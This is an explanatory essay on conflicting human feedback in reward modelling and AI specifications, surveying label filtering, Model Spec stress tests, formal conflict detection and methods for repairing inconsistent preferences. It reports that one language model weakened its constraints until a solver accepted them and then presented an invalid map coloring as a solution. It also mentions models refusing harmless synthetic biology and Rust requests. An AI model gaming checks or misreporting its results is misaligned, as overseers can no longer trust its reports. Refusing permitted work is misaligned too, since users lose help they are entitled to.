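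The system retrieves eight similar pairs for each mistake the reward model makes. For each correct prediction, it retrieves fewer pairs as the model's confidence rises, with four at 60 per cent confidence and one at 90 per cent. This concentrates the relabelling where a single reward fits the preferences poorly.

Liu and colleagues argue that cycles, near ties and conflicts between groups of annotators tend to occur in these areas. Theirs is the only one of the four studies to address cycles directly, but their system doesn't search for cycles or prove that any labels conflict. A reward model may also perform badly on a group of pairs because it was trained on too few similar examples.

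The second stage handles the remaining tens of millions of pairs without further human labelling. It uses a "gold" reward model, trained only on labels that people have verified. A pair passes the main filter if its label agrees with the gold model and with either the best first-stage reward model or a group of language-model judges. The researchers also tried reversing the labels of discarded pairs and adding them back.

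The gold model determines which labels pass this filter. Labels that pass can't conflict with one another, because the gold model's scores satisfy all of them. If the original labels form a cycle, at least one must fail.

In the hospital example, a gold model with weights (1, 1) would accept the statements from the operator, the safety officer and the manager, and reverse the ward worker's correction. The reversal is right if the software swapped the two paths. But if the ward worker was steering the robot off a wet floor, it turns a useful correction into false evidence, and the cleaned data would show no sign of a problem.

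Letting a trusted model overrule people assumes that the model is more likely to be right on each disputed pair, and that the people who trained it share the standards of the people it overrules. Liu and colleagues had fewer than 20 annotators, including some of the researchers. The annotators followed guidelines written for each pair, prioritised objective and uncontroversial pairs, and discarded pairs they couldn't decide. The researchers acknowledge that this may miss minority preferences. A gold model trained this way learns from few of the disputes in which a minority answer is most likely to be reasonable.

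### How many flagged labels were wrong?

To check the second stage, Liu and colleagues asked people to judge random samples of the labels the system had kept and of those it had reversed. They repeated the test with different reward models doing the filtering.

| Reward models used | People agreed with kept labels | People agreed with reversals |
|---|---|---|
| Two older models together | 71% | 60% |
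| Best first-stage model | 78% | 79% |
| Gold model | 84% | 88% |
| Best first-stage and gold models together | 86% | 92% |

The checkers judged 92 per cent of the labels flagged by the final system to be errors. They agreed with the other 8 per cent, so the system introduced errors by reversing those. With the older models, reversing the flagged labels would have corrected 60 per cent of them and made the other 40 per cent wrong. Disagreement with a reward model is therefore good evidence of a wrong label only if the model is good. The final system also missed errors, since the checkers rejected 14 per cent of the labels it kept.

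These figures don't measure how often dissenting people are wrong. Liu and colleagues put all the pairs that people had originally labelled into the first stage, so the labels reversed in the second stage came mostly from other models. Language models could relabel those pairs in the first stage, but this check didn't cover that relabelling.

The corrections improved the reward models. After eight rounds, a model trained on the original labels averaged 72.2 across benchmarks, while filtering raised the average to 79.0 and adding the reversed pairs raised it to 83.0. Without human guidance, filtering reached only 74.2 and adding the reversed pairs only 74.5, so most of the benefit depended on the verified labels. However, the benchmarks mostly contain pairs with a clear winner, so higher scores don't show that the models handle divided preferences any better.

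In a more direct test of human error, Liu and colleagues also had people relabel the verified pairs without help from language models. These annotators matched the careful labels on 81 per cent of objective pairs and 76 per cent of subjective ones. If the mismatches on the other 19 per cent of objective pairs were independent mistakes, two such annotators would disagree on about 31 per cent of objective pairs through error alone.

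This seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that most disagreement reflects taste or unclear prompts, but the two studies used different kinds of questions. About three quarters of the Skywork pairs counted as objective, and many asked for facts or code, where an annotator who doesn't check can easily miss a mistake. Zhang and colleagues studied open-ended requests, which leave more room for taste. A developer therefore needs to estimate the error rate separately for each kind of question.

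The 24 per cent of mismatches on subjective pairs are harder to interpret. The careful labels followed a written guideline for each pair, so an annotator who preferred the other response may have disagreed with the guideline or read it differently.

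## Can disagreement locate the ambiguous parts of a specification?

An annotator who disagrees with a careful label may have read the instructions differently. These instructions, or specification, can be a page of labelling rules or a long public document such as OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave. When a specification is ambiguous or contradicts itself, people can follow it carefully and still give conflicting labels.

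Suppose the hospital asks staff to choose the "more considerate" of two runs, one with speed 3 and clearance 1, the other with speed 1 and clearance 3. Someone who takes "considerate" to mean keeping a distance picks the slow run, which gives the difference (−2, 2), while someone who takes it to mean not holding people up picks the fast run, which gives (2, −2). The differences sum to zero, so no reward fits both answers.

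A contradictory specification can also make annotators disagree. If one rule requires the robot to stay a metre away from everybody and another forbids it from ever stopping in a corridor, it has to break one of them when the corridor is crowded. Both rules are clear, but annotators may differ about which matters more.

If all conflicting labels arose in these ways, specification writers could use them to find the passages that need rewriting. When the instructions are in formal logic, software can find those passages without annotators.

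### Instructions a robot cannot carry out together

In *Unsynthesizable Cores*, Raman and Kress-Gazit (2014) study robots that take instructions in restricted English. Software translates each sentence into temporal logic, a formal language for what must always be true or must keep happening, then tries to build a controller that obeys every sentence. If no such controller exists, their method returns a minimal conflict among the instructions, rather than among statements about a reward.

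One of their examples uses a map of a hospital:

1. Start in the kitchen.
2. Avoid the west hall.
3. Always activate your camera.
4. Patrol room r3.

The robot can't get from the kitchen to r3 without passing through the west hall, so instructions 1, 2 and 4 form the minimal conflict. The camera makes no difference. As with the operator, the safety officer and the ward worker, any two of the three instructions are compatible. For example, a robot that started in r3 could patrol it and still avoid the hall.

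To find the conflict, the software writes out what the instructions require at each of a fixed number of time steps and uses a logic solver to check whether any sequence of moves would satisfy them. It then traces the solver's contradiction back to the original sentences. If the number of steps is too small for the robot to reach r3 by any route, the contradiction involves only the map, which would mislead the user.

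Other conflicts arise only in certain situations. "Follow me" and "Avoid the kitchen" are compatible until the person walks into the kitchen. The software can demonstrate the conflict with a game in which the user moves the robot while the software controls the person and tries to make the robot fail. When the user tries to follow the person into the kitchen, the software displays the instruction that forbids it.

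The conflict identifies the sentences involved with certainty, because each sentence has exactly one meaning once the software has translated it. It still doesn't determine the remedy, since the user could either let the robot into the kitchen or promise to stay out of it. A chatbot's specification is much harder to translate because it relies on words such as "should" and "typically", and on exceptions and examples.

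### Using disagreement between models

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for unclear passages by comparing how different models behave. They reasoned that an ambiguous specification sends mixed signals during training, so models trained on it should respond differently where it is unclear. The experiment had four steps:

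1. The researchers started with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, such as "diplomatic cooperation", and drew 150,000 random pairs.
2. Language models turned each pair into a request that forced a trade-off between the two values. They also wrote versions in which the user clearly favoured one side. After the researchers removed refusals and incomplete outputs, over 410,000 scenarios remained.
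3. Twelve models responded: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, and one each from Google and xAI.
4. For each value, Claude 4 Opus described a range of possible responses, from strongly opposing the value (0) to strongly favouring it (6). These descriptions served as a rubric for scoring the twelve responses.

In one scenario, a user who is about to address the board wants a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs. Doing the task as asked conflicts with what is good for the business.

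Disagreement is the standard deviation of the models' scores, calculated for each of the two values. The larger one counts:

D = max(SD of scores on value 1, SD of scores on value 2).

The researchers treated a D of 1.5 or more as high disagreement. If six models score 5 and the other six score 2, D is exactly 1.5. When eleven of the twelve models agree, D reaches 1.5 only if the remaining model scores at the opposite end of the scale, such as 0 when the rest score 6. High-disagreement scenarios are therefore mostly ones that split the models into groups.

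Three judge models (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) then read the whole Model Spec and rated each OpenAI model's response as compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. A response failed if at least two judges rated it non-compliant or ambiguous. All five OpenAI models failed in 9.7 per cent of the scenarios where they disagreed most, compared with 0.7 per cent of those where they disagreed least.

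Zhang and colleagues focus on cases where all five responses fail. Five very different responses ought to include at least one that the document allows, so if none passes, perhaps no response could have.

### Passages that conflict or have two readings

In the main example, the principle "assume best intentions" contradicts the Spec's safety restrictions. Answering some requests could help either a legitimate researcher or somebody dangerous, and the Spec doesn't list the particular risk. A model that helps may break the safety rules, while one that refuses fails to assume good intentions.

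The instruction to "assume an objective point of view" is ambiguous. When a user asked about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions, one response stressed fairness and another stressed the market. Both gave reasonable arguments, but the judges found that both broke the rule. Zhang and colleagues point out that there may be no neutral position on such a question.

The judges also read the Spec differently from one another. On average, two judges agreed about 72 per cent of responses. Given how often each judge found a problem, chance alone would produce about 52 per cent agreement. Fleiss' kappa was therefore (72 − 52)/(100 − 52), or 0.42. The researchers examined these disagreements and attributed most of them to different readings of the principles. They give three examples:

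| Request | Why the response complied | Why it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| A home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change | Nothing in the curriculum was false (o3) | Leaving out established theories made it inaccurate (Claude 4 Sonnet) |
| A bank's method for assessing loans | The model gave only a teaching example and said so (Claude 4 Sonnet) | It gave financial advice without a disclaimer (o3) |
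| A relative's account of surviving the Holocaust, rewritten in slang and emojis | The model declined, as a conscientious employee may (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Users may have their own material transformed (Claude 4 Sonnet) |

An author could address the first case by stating whether a selective account can count as factual. The third is harder because the two judges relied on different principles, and the author would have to decide which takes priority.

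### Does the disagreement come from the document?

The complete failures are weaker evidence than the rise from 0.7 to 9.7 per cent suggests. Zhang and colleagues also checked 1,000 scenarios from each of three groups. The last column of the table below is calculated from their figures.

| Scenarios | At least one OpenAI model fails | All five fail | Share of the failures that are complete |
|---|---|---|---|
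| Random | 23.9% | 1.1% | 4.6% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 60.7% | 3.6% | 5.9% |
| High disagreement among the OpenAI models | 82.1% | 5.1% | 6.2% |

Disagreement strongly predicts that at least one model will fail. But among scenarios where at least one fails, the share where all five fail is similar in every group, and the difference between 4.6 and 6.2 per cent could easily be chance. Most of the rise in complete failures may therefore come from scenarios that are harder in general. In the researchers' favour, this share might have been expected to drop as disagreement increased, because more varied responses should make it more likely that at least one passes.

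The scenarios could increase both disagreement and failure. A user who insists on a one-sided answer makes a request harder to handle, regardless of the specification. The random group doesn't control for this because it comes from the same pool of scenarios that force trade-offs. A sample of ordinary requests would show how often these problems occur in normal use.

*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a question's format can affect apparent conflicts between values. The study asked 24 language models which of two values they prioritised, and let them answer "equal preference" or "depends". Between 48 and 100 per cent of each model's answers were neutral. A forced choice would have recorded a preference every time. This criticism applies only partly to the stress test, because its models wrote free responses and its scale had a midpoint. However, its requests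 were still designed so that no response could fully serve both values.

Models can also disagree for reasons unrelated to the specification's wording. Claude 4 Opus refused a harmless request for a study plan in synthetic biology because Anthropic had added a separate safety filter to the model. Several larger models refused a request for code that used "unsafe", a normal feature of the Rust programming language, while smaller models helped. Neither case requires rewriting any passage of the specification. Disagreement among all twelve models is especially hard to interpret because only five came from the company that wrote the Model Spec.

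Agreement can also hide a problem. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues argue that this follows the Spec's principles on accuracy but breaks its principle of presenting views from across the spectrum of opinion. A search for disagreement would have missed this tension because the models all resolved it the same way.

The judges are another source of uncertainty. The rate of complete failure in the high-disagreement scenarios rises from 9.7 to 49.4 per cent if one judge's objection is enough to fail a response. One of the judges, o3, was also one of the five models tested. The study did not have people label the same responses using the Spec, so it provides no direct evidence about which passages confuse human annotators.

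### Searching the text itself

Nobody appears to have repeated the stress test on the models and specifications of 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Spec as an evolving document, and Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* lists another update on 29 October 2026, so some of the passages that caused trouble in 2025 may have changed. A repeat could also cover the constitution that Anthropic now publishes for Claude. In 2025, the Model Spec was the only detailed document available.

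In the closest successor, *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026), Xie, Pawagi and colleagues search the text of the Model Spec for contradictions, without using disagreement. They argue that behaviour is an unreliable guide, partly because outsiders don't know which version of the Spec OpenAI used to train a given model.

They divide the Spec into 405 rules, each with a condition for when it applies and a requirement the response must then meet. Two rules conflict if some situation triggers both, no response can meet both requirements, and nothing elsewhere in the Spec settles the matter. "Follow me" and "Avoid the kitchen" conflict in this way once the person enters the kitchen.

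The 405 rules form more than 80,000 pairs, most of them unrelated, so the method sorts the rules into 32 groups by topic and level of authority. It ignores conflicts between levels because the Spec gives priority to the higher level. A language model searches each group for conflicts, and for each one it reports, it must describe a concrete situation and explain why the surrounding text doesn't resolve the conflict. It reported 13 conflicts, and the researchers confirmed five by hand. The people who maintain the Spec responded positively and began discussing them.

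In one of the five cases, a user asks the model to add comments to code that contains a syntax error and to return only the code. Under the Spec, the model should leave alone whatever the user didn't ask it to change, but generated code should typically run without syntax errors. The model breaks the first rule if it fixes the error and the second if it doesn't. One could reply that "typically" allows for exceptions, which would make the passage ambiguous rather than contradictory. Either way, two careful annotators could choose different responses.

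This result is easier to use than a collection of scenarios on which models disagree. Each of the 13 reports names two rules and a situation, which a reviewer can check against the text. Zhang and colleagues' search left 26,295 scenarios with high disagreement among OpenAI models, and someone would still have to work out which passage, if any, caused the disagreement in each.

But the audit's definition of conflict covers only pairs of rules, so it could miss three rules that conflict together while every pair is compatible, like the instructions about the kitchen, the hall and r3. It also doesn't look for single rules with two reasonable readings, such as the one about objectivity. Nobody knows how many conflicts it missed, since there is no complete list to compare its results with.

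### Comparing a specification with public judgement

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 participants in 19 countries and showed them prompts on which the ideal response might be a matter of opinion. Participants ranked four responses to each prompt and explained their choices. A reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, then ranked the same responses according to its interpretation of the Model Spec. On average, participants agreed with the model about 80 per cent of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

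OpenAI classed a proposed change as a clarification if what participants wanted fitted the existing principles but the wording allowed another reading. If the principles didn't support what participants wanted, the proposal was a change of principle.

The adopted change to the rule on political content was a clarification. The old wording, which OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) reproduces, allowed "general persuasive political content" that didn't exploit the characteristics of a person or group. A reader might have wondered whether a speech for a named candidate was "general". The Model Spec of 27 October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025) allows political content written for a broad audience, regardless of the politician, party or campaign, and gives a speech for "Candidate X" as an example of an acceptable response. Another acceptable example is a paragraph criticising conversion therapy,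 one of the subjects where the exercise had found gaps.

Many participants also supported allowing political content tailored to particular people and erotica for consenting adults, but OpenAI adopted neither proposal. The company cited the danger of large-scale political targeting and said that erotica needed more work on safeguards. The October Spec still restricts both. Participants seem to have disagreed with the policy itself, so clearer wording would not have resolved the disagreement.

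The exercise shows that comparing the Spec with public judgement can lead to useful edits. It can't show that people found a passage ambiguous, because the participants never read the Spec. Only the reasoning model did, and OpenAI acknowledges that a different model might have interpreted the text differently. A gap could therefore mean that the model misread the document, that the document is unclear, or that people wanted something else.

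OpenAI generated some of the proposals by having a model suggest edits and keeping those that brought the reasoning model's rankings closer to the participants'. Better agreement on those rankings is therefore partly a result of how the edits were selected. The company didn't show participants the final wording, so it doesn't know whether the edits captured what they meant. It also focused on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements for later work.

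### Rewriting the guidelines and measuring again

Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, come closer to a full test. They work on content moderation at Cisco, where labellers decide whether a conversation contains, for example, harassment. The definition of harassment was originally spread across a public description, a workbook for human reviewers and a prompt for a classifier. These contradicted one another on, for example, whether criticising a public figure's professional performance counts. Labellers who followed different documents could therefore disagree without making a mistake.

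Berlin and Swanda merged the documents into one detailed definition, which they call a constitution, and used disagreement to improve it. Language models from different companies labelled the same conversations. When the models disagreed, another program traced the disagreement to a section of the text and drafted an edit. A person then accepted, changed or rejected the edit, and the models labelled the conversations again. The finished definition of harassment is more than 300 lines long.

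The researchers tested the result on chatbot conversations they hadn't used for the revisions. With one-paragraph definitions, pairs of models disagreed on 2 to 66 conversations in every 1,000, depending on the models and the category. With the constitutions, the figure for the strongest models fell below 3, and the largest reduction was 57-fold. Much of the improvement came from explicit exclusions, such as fiction without a real target and hostility towards an AI.

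This is good evidence that a more detailed text makes capable models agree, including on new material. It is weaker evidence that using disagreements to choose what to edit worked, because the experiment compared a paragraph with a finished constitution, and a long definition written without looking at disagreements might have done almost as well. Comparing the constitution before and after the revisions would have separated the two effects.

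Human annotators read only the constitutions, so the study doesn't show whether the rewriting helped them. It does compare three people with three models, all using the same text to label 392 conversations. The table gives the number of conversations per 1,000 on which the members of each group weren't unanimous about whether the user intended harm.

| Category | Three people | Three models |
|---|---|---|
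| Harassment | 43.4 | 37.9 |
| Non-violent crime | 301.0 | 84.2 |
| Hate speech | 23.0 | 13.5 |

The difference for harassment is only about two conversations, but the difference for non-violent crime is large. Ambiguity in the text can't easily explain that difference, because both groups had the same text. In the cases where most people and most models gave opposite labels, Berlin and Swanda found that annotators often put a conversation in a neighbouring category, such as financial harm, without also marking it as non-violent crime. Annotators also reacted to alarming words without working through the definition. Berlin and Swanda suggest that the constitutions contain more detail than a person can keep in mind.

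If an author treats every human disagreement as a gap in the text, they might add more rules, which could make this problem worse. The models may also agree partly because they were trained on similar data, so their agreement doesn't prove that the text is clear.

A developer could test whether a passage confuses people by giving some annotators the old wording and others a new wording, while keeping the items and the rest of the guidelines the same. If the passage caused the disagreement, annotators with the new wording should disagree less on the items it covers and about as much on the others. Neither OpenAI nor Berlin and Swanda ran this experiment with human annotators.

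Even a successful rewrite may end disagreement only by imposing an answer. Once a definition of harassment excludes hostility towards an AI, everyone who follows it will agree, including those who think the rule is wrong. Aroyo and Welty found the same problem with precise guidelines. *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes marking each provision of a specification as settled, contested or underdetermined, and recording the positions it didn't adopt. The evidence so far comes from simulations of the revision process, and no models were trained on the resulting text.

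## What should be done once a contradiction is located?

Rewriting the instructions helps only if they caused the conflict. An analyst who has found a minimal conflict can also discard some of the statements, keep the conflicting rewards and act cautiously, stop trying to fit one simple reward to everyone, or ask the people involved to reconsider. Each response depends on a different assumption.

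| Response | What it assumes | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Ask people to reconsider | Somebody made a mistake and will recognise it | People change a sound answer to suit a bad model |
| Discard the fewest statements | Wrong statements are rare and independent | A few people noticed something that the rest missed |
| Keep both sides and stay uncertain | One true reward exists, and more evidence will come | Two groups want different things, so the uncertainty never ends |
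| Change the model | The statements are right and the reward is too simple | Groups with separate rewards share one robot |

### Asking people to reconsider

*Using a Segmenting Description approach in Multiple Criteria Decision Aiding* (Kadziński, Badura and Figueira, 2019) works through a hiring decision. A firm has 15 candidates for sales manager, each with three scores out of 100. After some interviews, the chief executive ranks five of the candidates.

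| Candidate | Sales experience | International experience | Human qualities | Executive's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 35 | 62 | 25 | Joint first |
| 9 | 9 | 62 | 88 | Joint first |
| 8 | 25 | 30 | 12 | Third |
| 14 | 62 | 43 | 0 | Fourth |
| 7 | 7 | 55 | 12 | Fifth |

The model rescales each criterion to run from 0 to 1 and gives it a weight. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ can't be negative and must sum to 1, and a preferred candidate must lead by at least 0.01.

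No weights reproduce this ranking. Candidate 6 has more sales experience than candidate 9 but scores much lower on human qualities, so a tie between them requires w₃ to be about 0.67 times w₁. Candidate 8 outscores candidate 14 only on human qualities, and only by 12 points, so ranking 8 higher requires w₃ to be about five times w₁ or more.

To find this clash, Kadziński and colleagues use a method that Bernard Roy published in 1963. Like Fourier–Motzkin elimination, it removes one weight at a time, but it also records which two inequalities produced each new one:

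1. The tie gives w₃ ≤ 0.67w₁, and the preference for 8 over 14 gives w₃ ≥ 4.97w₁ + 1.80w₂ + 0.08.
2. Together these give w₂ ≤ −2.39w₁ − 0.05.
3. Since w₂ can't be negative, w₁ ≤ −0.019, but w₁ can't be negative either.

Tracing the contradiction back through the records leads to the two judgements and the rule against negative weights. In the example, the executive responds by removing candidate 14 from the ranking. The remaining judgements are consistent with one another, with weights of 0.43 to 0.60 on sales experience, 0 to 0.28 on international experience and 0.29 to 0.40 on human qualities.

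After this repair, candidate 14 scores highest of all 15 under all the remaining weights, although the executive had placed this person fourth out of five. This can happen because the remaining judgements may imply the opposite of the one withdrawn. If the executive had withdrawn the tie instead, human qualities would get more than 80 per cent of the weight. Candidate 11, who has 100 for human qualities and only 6 for sales experience, would then score highest and get the job instead of candidate 14.

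The executive may not need to withdraw anything. Suppose a criterion's points need not all be worth the same. The following values fit the whole original ranking:

| Candidate | Sales experience | International experience | Human qualities | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| 9 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| 8 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| 14 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.42 |
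| 7 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.28 | 0.32 |

Here the first 12 points of human qualities are worth more than the next 76, which might be true for someone who considers a score of zero almost disqualifying. Values this flexible can fit many rankings, so the fit doesn't prove that the executive thinks this way. But an analyst who brings a contradiction back to the person should show what would follow from withdrawing each conflicting judgment, and should let the person reject the scoring rule instead.

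The executive is hypothetical, but experiments show that real people often revise inconsistent choices. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, paid participants to report which principles of consistent choice they wanted their decisions to satisfy. Participants then chose between lotteries and could reconsider any choice that broke a principle they had endorsed. Many changed the choice to fit the principle. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, also confront people with their inconsistent choices, because a first answer may be a mistake rather than a preference.

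Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants had accepted the principles beforehand, but nobody at the hospital has agreed that a good run depends only on speed and clearance. If the ward worker withdraws the correction after seeing the conflict, they might be admitting a mistake or just deferring to the software.

### Does naming the conflict help?

An analyst could report only that the statements conflict, or could name the ones that clash. In a doctoral thesis on planning software, Eifler tested explanations that use minimal conflicts between goals to tell users what they must give up to get what they asked for. The study compared crowdworkers with and without these explanations, 100 in each of three settings, and found that the explanations helped them find good trade-offs.

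*From Errors to Proofs* (Sarkar, 2026) compared the two kinds of report directly, but with language models in place of people. A model translated a written problem, such as drawing up a staff rota, into formal constraints, and a solver looked for a solution. If the constraints conflicted, either the model had mistranslated the problem or the problem had no solution. In one condition, the model was told only that the solver had found no solution. In the other, it received a minimal conflict among its constraints, found with the deletion filter. It could revise its translation up to three times.

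Of the 77 problems, 14 were impossible, and the right response was to report that. DeepSeek-V3.2 invented solutions to 11 of the 14 (79 per cent) when given the bare failure message, but to only one (7 per cent) when the message named the conflict. Gemma 4, the stronger model in this test, invented none in either condition. Its overall accuracy was 88.3 per cent with the bare message and 89.6 per cent when the message named the conflict, a difference of one problem.

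One impossible problem was to use three colours to colour a map of four regions that all border one another, so that no two neighbours matched. After the bare message, DeepSeek weakened its colouring rule until the solver accepted the program, then reported a map with two neighbours in the same colour. A developer who deletes feedback until some reward fits could make the same mistake.

However, the message that named the conflict also told the model to leave its constraints alone if the problem was impossible, a permission the bare message did not give. In the map problem, the conflict consisted of the colouring rule alone, so naming it revealed little, and the permission may have produced most of the effect. Testing a third message that gave the permission without naming the conflict would separate the two effects.

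Naming the conflict seems to have mattered more for a rota with six workers and five days. The seven conflicting constraints were the staffing requirement for the last day and each worker's limit on shifts. The model had made the staffing requirement stricter than the text did, and it corrected this in one step.

This is only indirect evidence about human feedback. The model could check each constraint against a written problem, which an analyst at the hospital could not do. All the constraints came from one translator, so none of the conflicts were between people with different aims. The benefit also appeared in only one of two models.

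### Ranking statements by credibility

If the people who gave the feedback are no longer available, the analyst can decide which statements to trust most. *Robust Ordinal Regression in case of Imprecise Evaluations* (Corrente, Greco and Słowiński, 2012) describes a way to do this that starts with the most credible statements and adds the others in stages.

At every stage, the analyst can check whether one option is necessarily or possibly preferred to another. It is necessarily preferred if it scores at least as high under every remaining reward, and possibly preferred if it does so under at least one. Later stages settle more comparisons, but the extra conclusions depend on less credible statements. If a stage leaves no reward, the analyst can go back to the previous stage.

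Suppose the hospital trusts the operator and the safety officer most, because they watched both runs side by side, then the manager, and finally the ward worker's push. The feedback is consistent through the first two stages but not the third, so the analyst keeps c1, c2 and c4. The hospital could instead rank the ward worker's correction first, because the ward worker was standing next to the robot. If the manager's statement then comes second, the set is empty at that stage, and the analyst keeps only c3.

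The ranking therefore determines the outcome, so it needs a justification independent of the conflict. It would be reasonable to rank people by how often they repeat their own answers, but not by job title, since that would put the ward worker last in every dispute.

*Preference Queries over Taxonomic Domains* (2025) instead orders statements by how specific they are. Suppose staff say that more clearance is better, but that less is better in one corridor where the robot must keep to the wall. If everything the specific statement covers also falls under the general one, the method treats the specific statement as an exception and applies the general one everywhere else, so neither statement has to be wrong. The rule can't settle the conflict between c1, c2 and c3, though, because none of them is a special case of another.

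### Discarding the fewest statements

The integer program described earlier finds the smallest set of statements to remove. But one statement can rank many pairs of outcomes, so removing few statements may still discard a lot of information. *Eliminating Inconsistencies among CP-Theory Qualitative Preferences* (Rauer, Basu and colleagues, 2026) compares the goal of removing the fewest statements with that of losing the fewest comparisons between outcomes.

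They use CP-theory, a language for preferences that may hold only under certain conditions. A program turns the statements into a network with an arrow from each preferred outcome to the one it beats, and the statements are inconsistent if the arrows form a cycle. Their small example has five statements about two properties. Here the properties are a robot's corridor (main or back) and its speed (slow or fast):

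| Statement | Comparisons it implies |
|---|---|
| p1: Slow beats fast, whatever the corridors | 4 |
| p2: In the main corridor, slow beats fast | 1, which p1 also implies |
| p3: Among fast runs, the main corridor beats the back one | 1 |
| p4: At equal speed, the back corridor beats the main one | 2 |
| p5: In the same corridor, fast beats slow | 2 |

At least two statements must be removed, either p3 and p5 or p4 and p5. Removing p3 and p5 loses three comparisons, while removing p4 and p5 loses four, so p3 and p5 are the better pair to remove under the second goal.

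Cutting individual arrows would be a mistake, because the remaining arrows may not match any set of statements. For example, a cut could remove only one of the two comparisons that p4 implies, so p4 would have to be both withdrawn and kept.

Both problems are NP-complete in the size of the network. If every arrow comes from its own statement, each becomes the classic problem of breaking all cycles by removing the fewest arrows, which is already NP-complete. Like Parker and Ryan's method, Rauer and colleagues' program searches for more cycles only when its current repair leaves some unbroken.

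They tested the program on randomly generated preferences, merging three consistent sets at a time to imitate three people. They used both CP-theory and a simpler language, CP-nets. The table shows one of the largest CP-net cases, with nine yes-or-no properties, 468 statements and 4,024 comparisons.

| Goal | Statements removed | Comparisons lost |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the fewest statements | 158 | 1,870 |
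| Lose the fewest comparisons | 256 | 1,720 |

Across all the CP-net cases, removing the fewest statements lost on average 1.06 times as many comparisons as necessary. Minimizing the comparisons lost meant removing 1.61 times as many statements as necessary. For CP-theory, the ratios were 1.3 and 1.56. Rauer and colleagues conclude that removing the fewest statements is a good compromise between the two goals.

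In this case, even the smallest repair discarded a third of the three simulated people's statements and almost half of the comparisons. The program could remove anywhere from 202 to 428 statements and still lose exactly 1,720 comparisons, so a solver that optimizes only the number of comparisons lost may discard far more feedback than necessary.

A less destructive option is to change statements instead of deleting them. *A new scaling MCDA procedure putting together pairwise comparison tables* (2019) does this for people who show how far apart two levels are by placing blank cards between them. If the gaps don't sum consistently, an integer program finds the fewest entries to change and new values for them. The person can then accept or reject each proposed value.

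None of these counts measures whether a statement is right. The smallest repair removes the ward worker's correction even if nobody else saw the wet floor. If there were forty such corrections, as in the earlier example, it would remove other people's statements instead, so the result partly depends on whom the hospital happened to ask.

Rauer and colleagues' program can also delete statements from only one person. They leave fairness between people to future work. An analyst could limit the share of statements that any person or group may lose, but this requires several statements from each. In the hospital example everyone gave one statement, so removing any statement removes all of someone's input.

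### Keeping both sides and staying uncertain

A robot that will get more information later doesn't have to decide immediately which feedback to trust. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, study what it should believe in the meantime. In their opening example, Alice says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. One method infers from her words that she prefers toast, and another infers from her behaviour that she prefers cake, both with high confidence. At least one must be wrong. Alice may have said she wanted toast only to impress her friends, or she may eat cake in moments of weakness.

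The standard way to combine evidence is to multiply likelihoods, which works if each source's model is right. Suppose one source gives an estimate of 0 for a weight and the other gives 10, each with a standard deviation of 1. Multiplying the two bell curves gives a new one centred on 5 with a standard deviation of 0.71. The combined estimate has less uncertainty than either original, even though its central value is extremely unlikely under both.

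Krasheninnikov and colleagues want the robot to hold a broader range of candidate rewards, each with a probability. They propose four requirements:

1. **Mixed weights.** Each source may be wrong about different features, so the range should include every reward that takes each weight from one source or the other.
2. **Intermediate trade-offs.** The true exchange rate between two features may lie between those of the sources, so the range should cover the rates in between.
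3. **Shared behaviour.** If both sources lead to the same behaviour, most of the candidate rewards should too. A robot whose sources both favour washing dishes with soap shouldn't need to ask about soap.
4. **Balance.** The behaviour that each source favours should be about equally likely, even if one source uses larger numbers.

A flight-booking example illustrates the second requirement. An assistant can book Alice one of four flights. She said she wanted the shortest, which the assistant records as weights of −1 on each dollar and −9 on each hour. Her past bookings were mostly cheap, which gives weights of −9 on each dollar and −1 on each hour. An hour of her time is therefore worth $9 based on what she said, but only about 11 cents based on her bookings. The table shows which flight is best at each value of her time.

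| Flight | Best if an hour is worth |
|---|---|
| $1, 9 hours | Less than $0.25 |
| $2, 5 hours | $0.25 to $1.33 |
| $6, 2 hours | $1.33 to $3 |
| $9, 1 hour | More than $3 |

The two sources choose the flights at opposite ends, but Alice could want either of the middle flights. An assistant that considers only the two original rewards would never ask about them. Mixing the weights adds two more candidate rewards, (−1, −1) and (−9, −9), but both value an hour at $1 and choose the $2 flight. The $6 flight would still be missing, so intermediate trade-offs need their own requirement.

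Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), blends behaviour instead of weights:

1. Draw a random proportion b between 0 and 1.
2. Simulate a set of runs. Each run follows the first source's reward with probability b, and otherwise follows the second's.
3. Fit a single reward to the whole set, as if one person had produced it.
4. Repeat with new values of b, and keep all the fitted rewards as the candidates.

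Krasheninnikov and colleagues prove that each fitted reward leads to average behaviour between that of the two sources. Judged by the true reward, following any of them is therefore at least as good as following the worse source. A variant called MIRD-IF also simulates runs from every mixture of the sources' weights. The table compares both methods with two simpler ones.

| Method | Mixed weights | Intermediate trade-offs | Shared behaviour | Balance |
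|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the two rewards | No | No | Only if the sources agree on all behaviour | No |
| Multiply bell curves | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| MIRD | No | No | Yes, even for one aspect of behaviour | Yes |
| MIRD-IF | Yes | Yes | Only if every mixture of weights agrees too | Yes |

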